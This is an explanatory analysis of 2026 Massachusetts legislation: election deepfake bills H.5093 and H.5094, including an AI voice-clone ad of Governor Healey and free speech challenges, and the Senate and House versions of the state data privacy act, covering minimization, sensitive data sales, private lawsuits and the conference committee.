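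A candidate whose voice or likeness appears in such media could ask a court to stop its distribution, or sue for damages and attorney's fees. The attorney general could also seek a court order. The plaintiff would have to prove the violation by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" used in most civil cases but lower than the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt." Damages would usually come long after the election, so the court order matters most to a candidate, and the high standard makes a quick order harder to get.

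The bill exempts satire and parody. It also exempts broadcasters and streaming services that are paid to run an ad, and news programs that show deceptive media but make clear that it may not be authentic. Websites, newspapers and magazines have an exemption too.

H.5094 covers audio and video that is meant to influence a vote on a candidate or ballot question and contains synthetic media, meaning material that generative AI substantially produced. It has no 90-day limit and applies whether or not the material is deceptive. Ads would have to disclose the synthetic media at the beginning and the end, and a violation would carry a fine of up to $1,000, which a campaign for governor could easily treat as an advertising expense. Representative Marcus Vaughn filed an amendment to raise the penalties for repeat offenders but withdrew it.

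The House adopted an amendment from Minority Leader Bradley Jones to exempt broadcasters and streaming services. According to the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *Journal of the House* (2026), the exemption applies when they are paid to run "materially deceptive" media. That term comes from H.5093, while H.5094 covers synthetic media of any kind. Read literally, the amendment would exempt a station that ran a deceptive ad but not one that ran an honest ad made with AI. In *How I Voted on H.5094 and H.5093* (2026), Representative Mark Sylvia described the purpose more sensibly, saying that the penalties should fall on whoever produced the content.

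### The Healey voice clone

Three weeks before the House voted, Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican candidate for governor, posted a fake radio ad on Instagram with an AI-generated copy of Healey's voice. WBUR's *Republican candidate for Mass. governor uses AI-assisted ad in unregulated landscape* (2026) dated the post to January 20, the day Healey launched her reelection campaign. In the ad, the voice announces her candidacy, then takes credit for high electricity rates and the loss of more than 12,000 private sector jobs to Republican states. The caption suggested that Healey's own ads might sound like this "if she was honest".

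The campaign confirmed that it had used AI and called the ad a parody. The ad contained no disclosure, and the voice had only "an almost imperceptible robotic tinge", according to NHPR's *AI campaign ad tests limits of 'deepfakes' in Massachusetts elections* (2026). Representative Kate Lipper-Garabedian (2026) mentioned "a major social media ad for the gubernatorial race" when explaining the need for the two bills.

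H.5093 would not have applied when Shortsleeve posted the ad. The City of Cambridge's candidate list (2026) lists the state primary on September 1, so the 90-day period began on June 3, more than four months after the post. If the campaign had reposted the ad in the summer, Healey could have shown that it knew she had never spoken those words and wanted to damage her reputation. The parody exemption would probably still have protected the ad, because the caption made clear that it was a joke and few listeners would believe that a governor was boasting about driving employers away. The exemption would be less certain for a copy that circulated without the caption.

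The disclosure rule in H.5094 fits the ad better because it has no time limit or parody exemption. But it covers only communications that someone "paid for", and posting on Instagram is free. If the campaign did not pay to promote the ad, its liability could depend on whether paying someone to produce a clip counts as paying for the communication. Representative David LeBoeuf filed an amendment titled "Closing disclosure loopholes on internet advertisements", which the Massachusetts General Court lists as withdrawn. Lawmakers cited the ad as a reason to pass the two bills, but possibly neither would have covered it.

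In a second case, Representative Marc Lombardo posted an AI-generated image on March 11 of his opponent, Daniel Darris-O'Connor, joining hands with New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as Jonas (2026) reported in *AI attack ads are hitting Massachusetts political campaigns*. This case shows another gap, because H.5094 covers only audio and video, so a still image needs no label. H.5093 does cover images, but this one was also too early for the 90-day period. Deehan (2026) wrote in *AI-generated attack ads are already slopping up Mass. races* that the image looked like an old newspaper page and had the physically impossible pose typical of AI images, and called "materially deceptive" a standard that is easy to dispute. Lombardo was one of the three members who had voted against H.5093.

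### The free speech objection

Representative John Gaskey, another of the three, told the Daily Hampshire Gazette that the bill was vague and would have a chilling effect on First Amendment rights. He also objected that two 90-day periods, one before the primary and one before the general election, would mean almost six months of enforcement. In 2026 the periods would have overlapped, covering the five months from June 3 to November 3.

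Twenty-nine states have laws on election deepfakes in effect, but courts have struck down California's and Hawaii's on First Amendment grounds, as Curi and Deehan reported. A court struck down one California law in August 2025 because it covered speech "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's electoral prospects. The court also found that requiring a disclaimer on satire and parody was too burdensome, according to WBUR.

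A Massachusetts precedent, *Commonwealth v. Lucas*, may matter more. The Supreme Judicial Court unanimously struck down a 1946 state law that made it a crime to publish certain false statements about candidates, ruling that it violated the right to free speech (Salsberg, *State Supreme Court strikes down law barring false campaign statements*). The case began with fliers that, according to a Cape Cod legislator, accused him of putting the interests of sex offenders ahead of families. The justices relied on the state constitution, so H.5093 could survive a First Amendment challenge and still fail in a state court. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2015) had argued in the case that judging political claims is the people's responsibility.

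Supporters of H.5093 have some good replies. Like California's law, the bill requires actual malice, but it also requires an intent to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive voters, where California's law had a looser test of likely harm. The bill exempts parody without requiring a label, and its remedies are civil, while the law in *Lucas* was criminal. A forged recording also differs from a false accusation, because voters who read a hostile flier know that it comes from an opponent, while a convincing fake seems to be evidence of what the candidate said.

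That last reply does not support the ban on false information about endorsements, which could apply to an ordinary printed flier. The ban is close to what the court struck down in 2015. False information about the date of an election is easier to regulate because it has nothing to do with anyone's political opinions.

Gaskey proposed an amendment that would have shortened the period to 30 days and limited the ban on deceptive media to synthetic media that purports to be authentic. Before blocking a communication, a court would have had to hold a hearing and find that no milder remedy, such as a disclaimer, would be enough. A clear label would have been a defense. The House rejected the amendment 145 to 12. Sylvia argued that the amendment would have defeated the purpose of the bill, which was about "misinformation/intent and not free speech". This is a weak answer after *Lucas*, where the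 court treated false campaign statements as protected speech. The hearing and the defense for labeled media would have made the bill easier to defend and still let candidates stop a convincing, unlabeled fake.

H.5094 is less restrictive because it bans nothing, but it would require a label on parody, as California's law did. H.5093 avoids this weakness. Another of Vaughn's proposals, *Amendment #2 to H5094*, would have exempted clearly identified satire that no reasonable person would take as fact, but Vaughn withdrew it.

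### In the Senate

Both bills went to Senate Ways and Means, where several of the broader AI bills had also stopped. They were still in the Senate in late August, according to Curi and Deehan. Senate members of the technology committee had approved their own bill, S.2631 (2025), by 6 votes to 0 in October 2025. It has the same title as H.5093 but is narrower. According to WBUR, it covers false information about voting procedures, certification and endorsements, so it would not cover most fake recordings of a candidate. The Senate has not publicly explained the delay. It may prefer this narrower approach or may doubt that the House's would survive in court.

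Sylvia had said that the House intended H.5093 for the 2026 elections, but Massachusetts had no rules on campaign deepfakes during those elections. Lehman (2026) reported in *AI-generated campaign ads raise concerns about misleading voters ahead of elections* that several candidates for governor and the legislature used AI-generated video, audio or photos. A disclosure law might not have changed much, since Goldin (2026) found in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that state laws had not stopped campaigns elsewhere from running AI ads without disclosure.

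The bills have little chance of passing before the session ends. The new rule that allows formal sessions after July 31 does not help them, because neither was in a conference committee by that date. They could still pass in an informal session, where a single objection is usually enough to block a bill. H.5094, which no representative opposed, has the better chance. If neither passes, supporters will have to file them again.

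## The data privacy act

The data privacy act has come closer to becoming law than the election bills. The Senate passed its version, S.2619, 40 to 0 on September 25, 2025, and the House passed H.5479 146 to 0 on June 4, 2026. Both versions would regulate how companies collect and sell personal data, but they differ on what companies may sell and who can sue them.

An earlier attempt, S.25 and H.83, failed in the 2023-2024 session. The bills followed a federal bill that a US House committee had approved 53 to 2 but Congress never enacted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) argued that Massachusetts could use a compromise that both parties had already negotiated. In 2025 Senator Michael Moore, the sponsor of S.49, filed a new privacy bill, S.45, which became S.2619 after two committees rewrote it. That November, the technology committee combined several representatives'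 petitions into *House No. 4746* (2025). In June 2026 the House replaced the Senate's text with its own.

### Coverage and exemptions

The Senate's text, *An Act establishing the Massachusetts data privacy act* (2025), covers companies that handled the personal data of at least 60,000 Massachusetts residents in the previous year. It also covers those that handled 20,000 residents' data and made at least 20% of their revenue from selling personal data, and any that handled data on reproductive or sexual health.

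The House's version of the bill applies to more small businesses than the Senate's. *Text of House amendments to the Senate Bill* (2026) sets its main threshold at 100,000 residents. WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026) and Larson (2026), a lobbyist for the business group Associated Industries of Massachusetts (AIM), gave only that figure. But the House's text also covers any company that serves Massachusetts residents and handled sensitive data, with no minimum number of people. Login details count as sensitive data, so the bill would cover a small bookshop whose website lets customers create accounts.

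Both versions exempt government agencies, many banks and brokers, and data that federal laws on health, credit and education records already regulate. The House version also exempts universities and every organization subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The Senate version exempts HIPAA organizations only if they handled the data of 60,000 people or fewer, so a large hospital would have to follow that version's rules for data that HIPAA does not protect. In both versions, exempt organizations would still face limits on selling sensitive data.

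### Limits on collection

The House and Senate lists of sensitive data both include health conditions, fingerprints, genetic data, race, religion, immigration status, sexual orientation and precise location. The House adds union membership, military service and data from fitness and wellness apps. It also treats all data about anyone known to be under 18 as sensitive, while the Senate sets the age at 13.

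Data minimization means that a company may collect only the personal data it needs, but the Senate and House versions define that need differently. In the Senate's version, the data must be reasonably necessary to provide a specific product or service the consumer requested, and sensitive data must be "strictly necessary" for that purpose. In the House's version, the data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to purposes the company has disclosed, and those purposes must fit what consumers would reasonably expect. The House's version would also require consent to collect sensitive data.

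The Senate's text would bar a recipe app from collecting its users' contact lists to advertise itself to their friends, because the app doesn't need those lists to provide recipes. Under the House's text, the company could disclose this purpose in its privacy notice, and the legality would depend on whether users would reasonably expect a recipe app to do this. They probably would not, but the company would have more room to argue about what users expect than about what the app needs to provide recipes.

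### Rights, minors and discrimination

People could ask a company what data it holds about them, including inferences it has drawn, and could correct the data, delete it or take a copy elsewhere. They could opt out of the sale of their data and of targeted advertising (ads based on their activity on other companies' websites and apps). A browser setting could send the opt-out automatically. Companies would have 45 days to answer a request, and could take another 20 days under the Senate's version or another 45 under the House's.

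People would learn more about where their data went under the Senate bill, which would require a company to list the third parties that received a particular person's data. The House bill would let the company list the buyers of anyone's data instead, so a person might not learn whether those buyers received their data.

Both texts ban selling minors' data or using it for targeted advertising. The Senate's ban applies if a company knew or should have known that a user was under 18. The House's ban requires actual knowledge or willful disregard, which would be harder to prove against a company that never asks for users' ages.

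The civil rights provisions would stop companies from using personal data to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, disability or religion. Companies could still use such data to test their own systems for bias or to attract a more diverse pool of customers. The House's version applies only to a company that "unlawfully discriminates", which seems to limit it to conduct that other laws already forbid. The Senate's version omits "unlawfully" and could cover more conduct, but courts would have to decide how much more.

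### Profiling and AI

Both texts cover profiling without mentioning AI. Profiling means processing personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's health, finances or behavior. People could opt out of profiling for "solely automated" decisions about loans, housing, insurance, jobs, health care and similar matters. A company might avoid this rule by having an employee briefly review each decision.

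The Senate text also covers decisions in which profiling is only one factor. A person could question the result and learn the reason for it and what they might do to get a different one. If the data was wrong, they could have it corrected and the decision reconsidered. The House text has no equivalent.

Both texts include decisions about jobs in their lists of important decisions, but exempt data about applicants and employees that a company uses in that context. They would therefore do little to regulate hiring software, the subject of several of the stalled AI bills.

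Unlike S.31 and S.2539, the privacy act has no specific rule on AI training data. A Senate floor amendment addressed consent to train AI with personal data, but its sponsor withdrew it. Representative Steven Howitt filed a House amendment titled "Artificial Intelligence Disclosure", but the House's final text contains no AI disclosure requirement. The act's general limits on collecting data and putting it to new uses would still apply to a company that trained a model on its customers' messages, but not to much of the text that developers take from the web, because both versions exclude most publicly available information.

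### A fitness app that sells heart rates and locations

Suppose a fitness app records adult users' heart rates and tracks their runs by GPS. The company wants to sell both kinds of data, linked to each user's phone, to an advertising firm.

The company could not sell the GPS data under either text. Both ban the sale of precise location data, meaning data that places a person or device within 1,750 feet (about a third of a mile), even if the user consents. The ban also protects visitors from other states. In their summary, House leaders called this especially important for people who travel to Massachusetts for reproductive or gender-affirming care. The House's text would let the company sell a vaguer location, such as the user's town, unless the user opted out. The Senate's text probably would not let the company sell the town if it came from GPS data, because the company could process that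 data only to provide the service.

The House's definition of sensitive data expressly includes data from fitness apps, so the company would need each user's consent to sell their heart-rate data. It could not hide the request in its terms of use or deny service to people who refused. If a user later withdrew consent, the company would have 15 days to stop.

The Senate bill would ban the sale of sensitive data altogether, but its definition of sensitive data has no category for fitness apps. The ban would cover a heart rate only if it "describes or reveals" a physical health condition. A record of an irregular heartbeat does, but a normal reading after a run might not, in which case the company could sell it as ordinary personal data unless the user opted out. The Senate's ban could therefore protect heart rates less well than the House's consent rule. Combining the House's definition with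 the Senate's ban would solve this.

Who could sue over a violation would depend on the number of users in Massachusetts:

| Users in Massachusetts | Senate's text | House's text |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | Attorney general | Attorney general or users |
| 50,000 | Nobody, because the act does not apply | Attorney general |

The second row applies if the app does not track reproductive health and data sales bring in less than 20% of revenue. The Senate's version would then not cover the smaller company, which could sell even the GPS data. The Senate's ban on sales is stricter, but the House's would apply to more apps.

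### Selling sensitive data with consent

The House would let companies sell sensitive data with the consumer's consent, except for precise location and minors' data. The ACLU of Massachusetts praised the Senate's complete ban on such sales for keeping deeply personal information off the open market. In an appeal to supporters, *Lawmakers should finish what they started*, it argued that political extremists, stalkers and identity thieves benefit from the lack of a privacy law.

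Representative Tricia Farley-Bouvier, who helped lead the House's effort, told WBUR that she wanted "a balanced bill" and that clear, informed consent would give consumers a lot of protection. She said people might consent by pressing a button, but it would have to be much clearer than what they see now. The House's text partly supports her view, since it rules out misleading designs and penalties for refusing consent.

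People cannot easily take back consent to a sale of their data. If they withdrew it, the seller would have to stop using the data, but the House's text does not require it to recover copies it has already sold. A person might also agree to a sale without knowing who will hold the data in five years. A ban avoids these problems, but it could also block sales that people want, such as a patient selling genetic data to a research company. The Senate's text strengthens the case for a ban by including an exception for disclosures that a consumer knowingly directs.

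### The dispute over data minimization

Business groups object more to the Senate's limits on collection. In the *MA Business and Nonprofit Associations Letter to Data Privacy Conference Committee* (2026), 29 organizations called the phrase "requested by the consumer" ambiguous and the Maryland law behind it untested. They preferred the House's standard, which resembles Connecticut's, and warned that the Senate's would make it harder for small businesses and nonprofits to find customers through digital ads.

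CommonWealth Beacon's *Local businesses not just big tech push back on data privacy legislation* describes a survey of 100 small Massachusetts businesses, commissioned by AIM. Nearly six in ten expected restrictions on data collection to hurt them, and 75% used anonymized customer location data to choose where to advertise or open new sites. The survey is weak evidence against the Senate's bill. Many small firms would fall below the bill's 60,000-person threshold, and neither version restricts properly anonymized data the way it restricts personal data. AIM was also lobbying against the bill.

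Ryan Kearney of the Retailers Association of Massachusetts compared targeted advertising to walking around a "virtual mall" where shoppers discover new products. Both texts would still let companies show targeted ads to adults who have not opted out, and neither text's definition of targeted advertising includes ads based on a company's own website or a person's current search. But the Senate's text would stop companies from collecting extra data just to improve their ads. Kearney's complaint about the cost of complying with an unusual state law is fair, especially for firms that operate across New England.

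When the House bill passed, EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, made the main argument for strict limits, which is that limiting collection spares people from working through endless privacy policies and opt-out forms (EPIC, *Massachusetts House Stands Up for Privacy Rights*, 2026). This argument favors the Senate version even more, because the House version still depends partly on what companies write in their privacy notices.

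### Private lawsuits

The Senate's version of the act does not allow private lawsuits. It makes a violation an unfair or deceptive practice under Chapter 93A, which individuals can normally sue under, but gives the attorney general "exclusive authority" to sue. The attorney general could seek damages and penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. Until June 2027, a company would usually have 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general could sue.

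The House's text uses almost the same sentence but limits the attorney general's exclusive authority to companies that are not "large data holders". A large data holder is a company that handled the personal data of more than two million residents, apart from payment data, or the sensitive data of more than 200,000. Individuals could sue large data holders under Chapter 93A, including through class actions. The court would reduce any restitution in a class action by the amount the attorney general had already recovered for consumers over the same violation.

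The House's wording puts the attorney general's powers to seek punitive damages and make a company give up data in the same sentence, so they seem to apply only to smaller companies. Against a large data holder, the attorney general might have to rely on the ordinary powers in section 4 of Chapter 93A. The House almost certainly did not mean to give the state weaker powers against the biggest companies, and the conference committee could easily fix the wording.

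Farley-Bouvier said private lawsuits were aimed at the "big tech industry" and that she wanted to protect local businesses. The ACLU argues that people can already sue under Chapter 93A when companies treat them unfairly, and that a privacy law should give them the same power.

The 29 business and nonprofit groups called private lawsuits "an existential threat to the Massachusetts economy". That is an exaggeration, because the House's version would not let anyone sue most small businesses under the act. The groups are right that Massachusetts would be an outlier, since none of the roughly 20 other states with comprehensive privacy laws includes a private right of action, according to CommonWealth Beacon. The lack of precedent makes the costs harder to predict, but it does not show that the other states were right to leave out private lawsuits.

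The groups also pointed to unsuccessful lawsuits against healthcare providers under the state's wiretap law, which were expensive to defend. The warning about costs is reasonable, but those suits were brought in a state without a general privacy statute, and clearer rules might leave less to dispute.

Their most practical objection is that small firms would have to prove they were not large data holders, and that many would settle to avoid the expense. The House text does not put the burden of proof on the company. Still, only the company knows how many people's data it holds, so it might have to produce records before a court would dismiss the case. The legislature could reduce this problem by letting a company submit a sworn count at the start of the case.

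The letter leaves out a better argument against the House's definition. Because login details are sensitive data, a supermarket chain with online accounts for 200,001 Massachusetts residents would be a large data holder, though most people wouldn't call it big tech. The definition also includes companies that only process data for others, such as cloud providers. BSA (2026), a software trade group, raised concerns with the conference committee about private lawsuits and the bills' broad definitions of processors. Leaving login details out of the 200,000 count would bring the House's text closer to Farley-Bouvier's stated aim.

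### The conference committee

The Senate rejected the House's changes on June 11, 2026, and by June 17 both chambers had appointed negotiators. The Senate's negotiators are Majority Leader Cynthia Creem, Barry Finegold and Patrick O'Connor, and the House's are Majority Leader Michael Moran, Farley-Bouvier and David Vieira.

Both camps asked the committee to combine the bills, but in opposite ways. The business groups want the Senate bill's enforcement provisions and the House bill's data minimization rules. EPIC and Consumer Reports want the Senate bill's strict rules on sensitive data and the House bill's provision for private lawsuits, according to Consumer Reports' *CR and EPIC offer guidance*. A compromise between the chambers could produce a law much stronger or much weaker than either bill.

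Under the 2025 rule change, the chambers can still vote on a report from this committee. In October, *To maximize consumer protection, new data privacy law* (Suresh, 2026) still called for a private right of action. *Beacon Hill Roll Call* (Katzen, 2026) reported that neither chamber held a roll call in the week of November 23. The committee had announced no agreement by early December, when advocates were still asking for a final text.

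If the committee agrees, it will probably have to change the Senate's start date of January 1, 2027, which is four days before the session's bills expire. The House's version would take effect on July 1, 2027, and require the attorney general to issue regulations by May 1.

Another conference committee has reportedly reached a deal on a statewide school cellphone ban and social media legislation, four months after the old deadline. In *Reports suggest MA lawmakers came out of closed door negotiations* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future opposes the social media provisions as a form of surveillance. The deal suggests that conference committees can still settle disputed bills this late in the session. It also puts social media legislation ahead of data privacy, although Farley-Bouvier told WBUR in June that "we have to do data privacy first".
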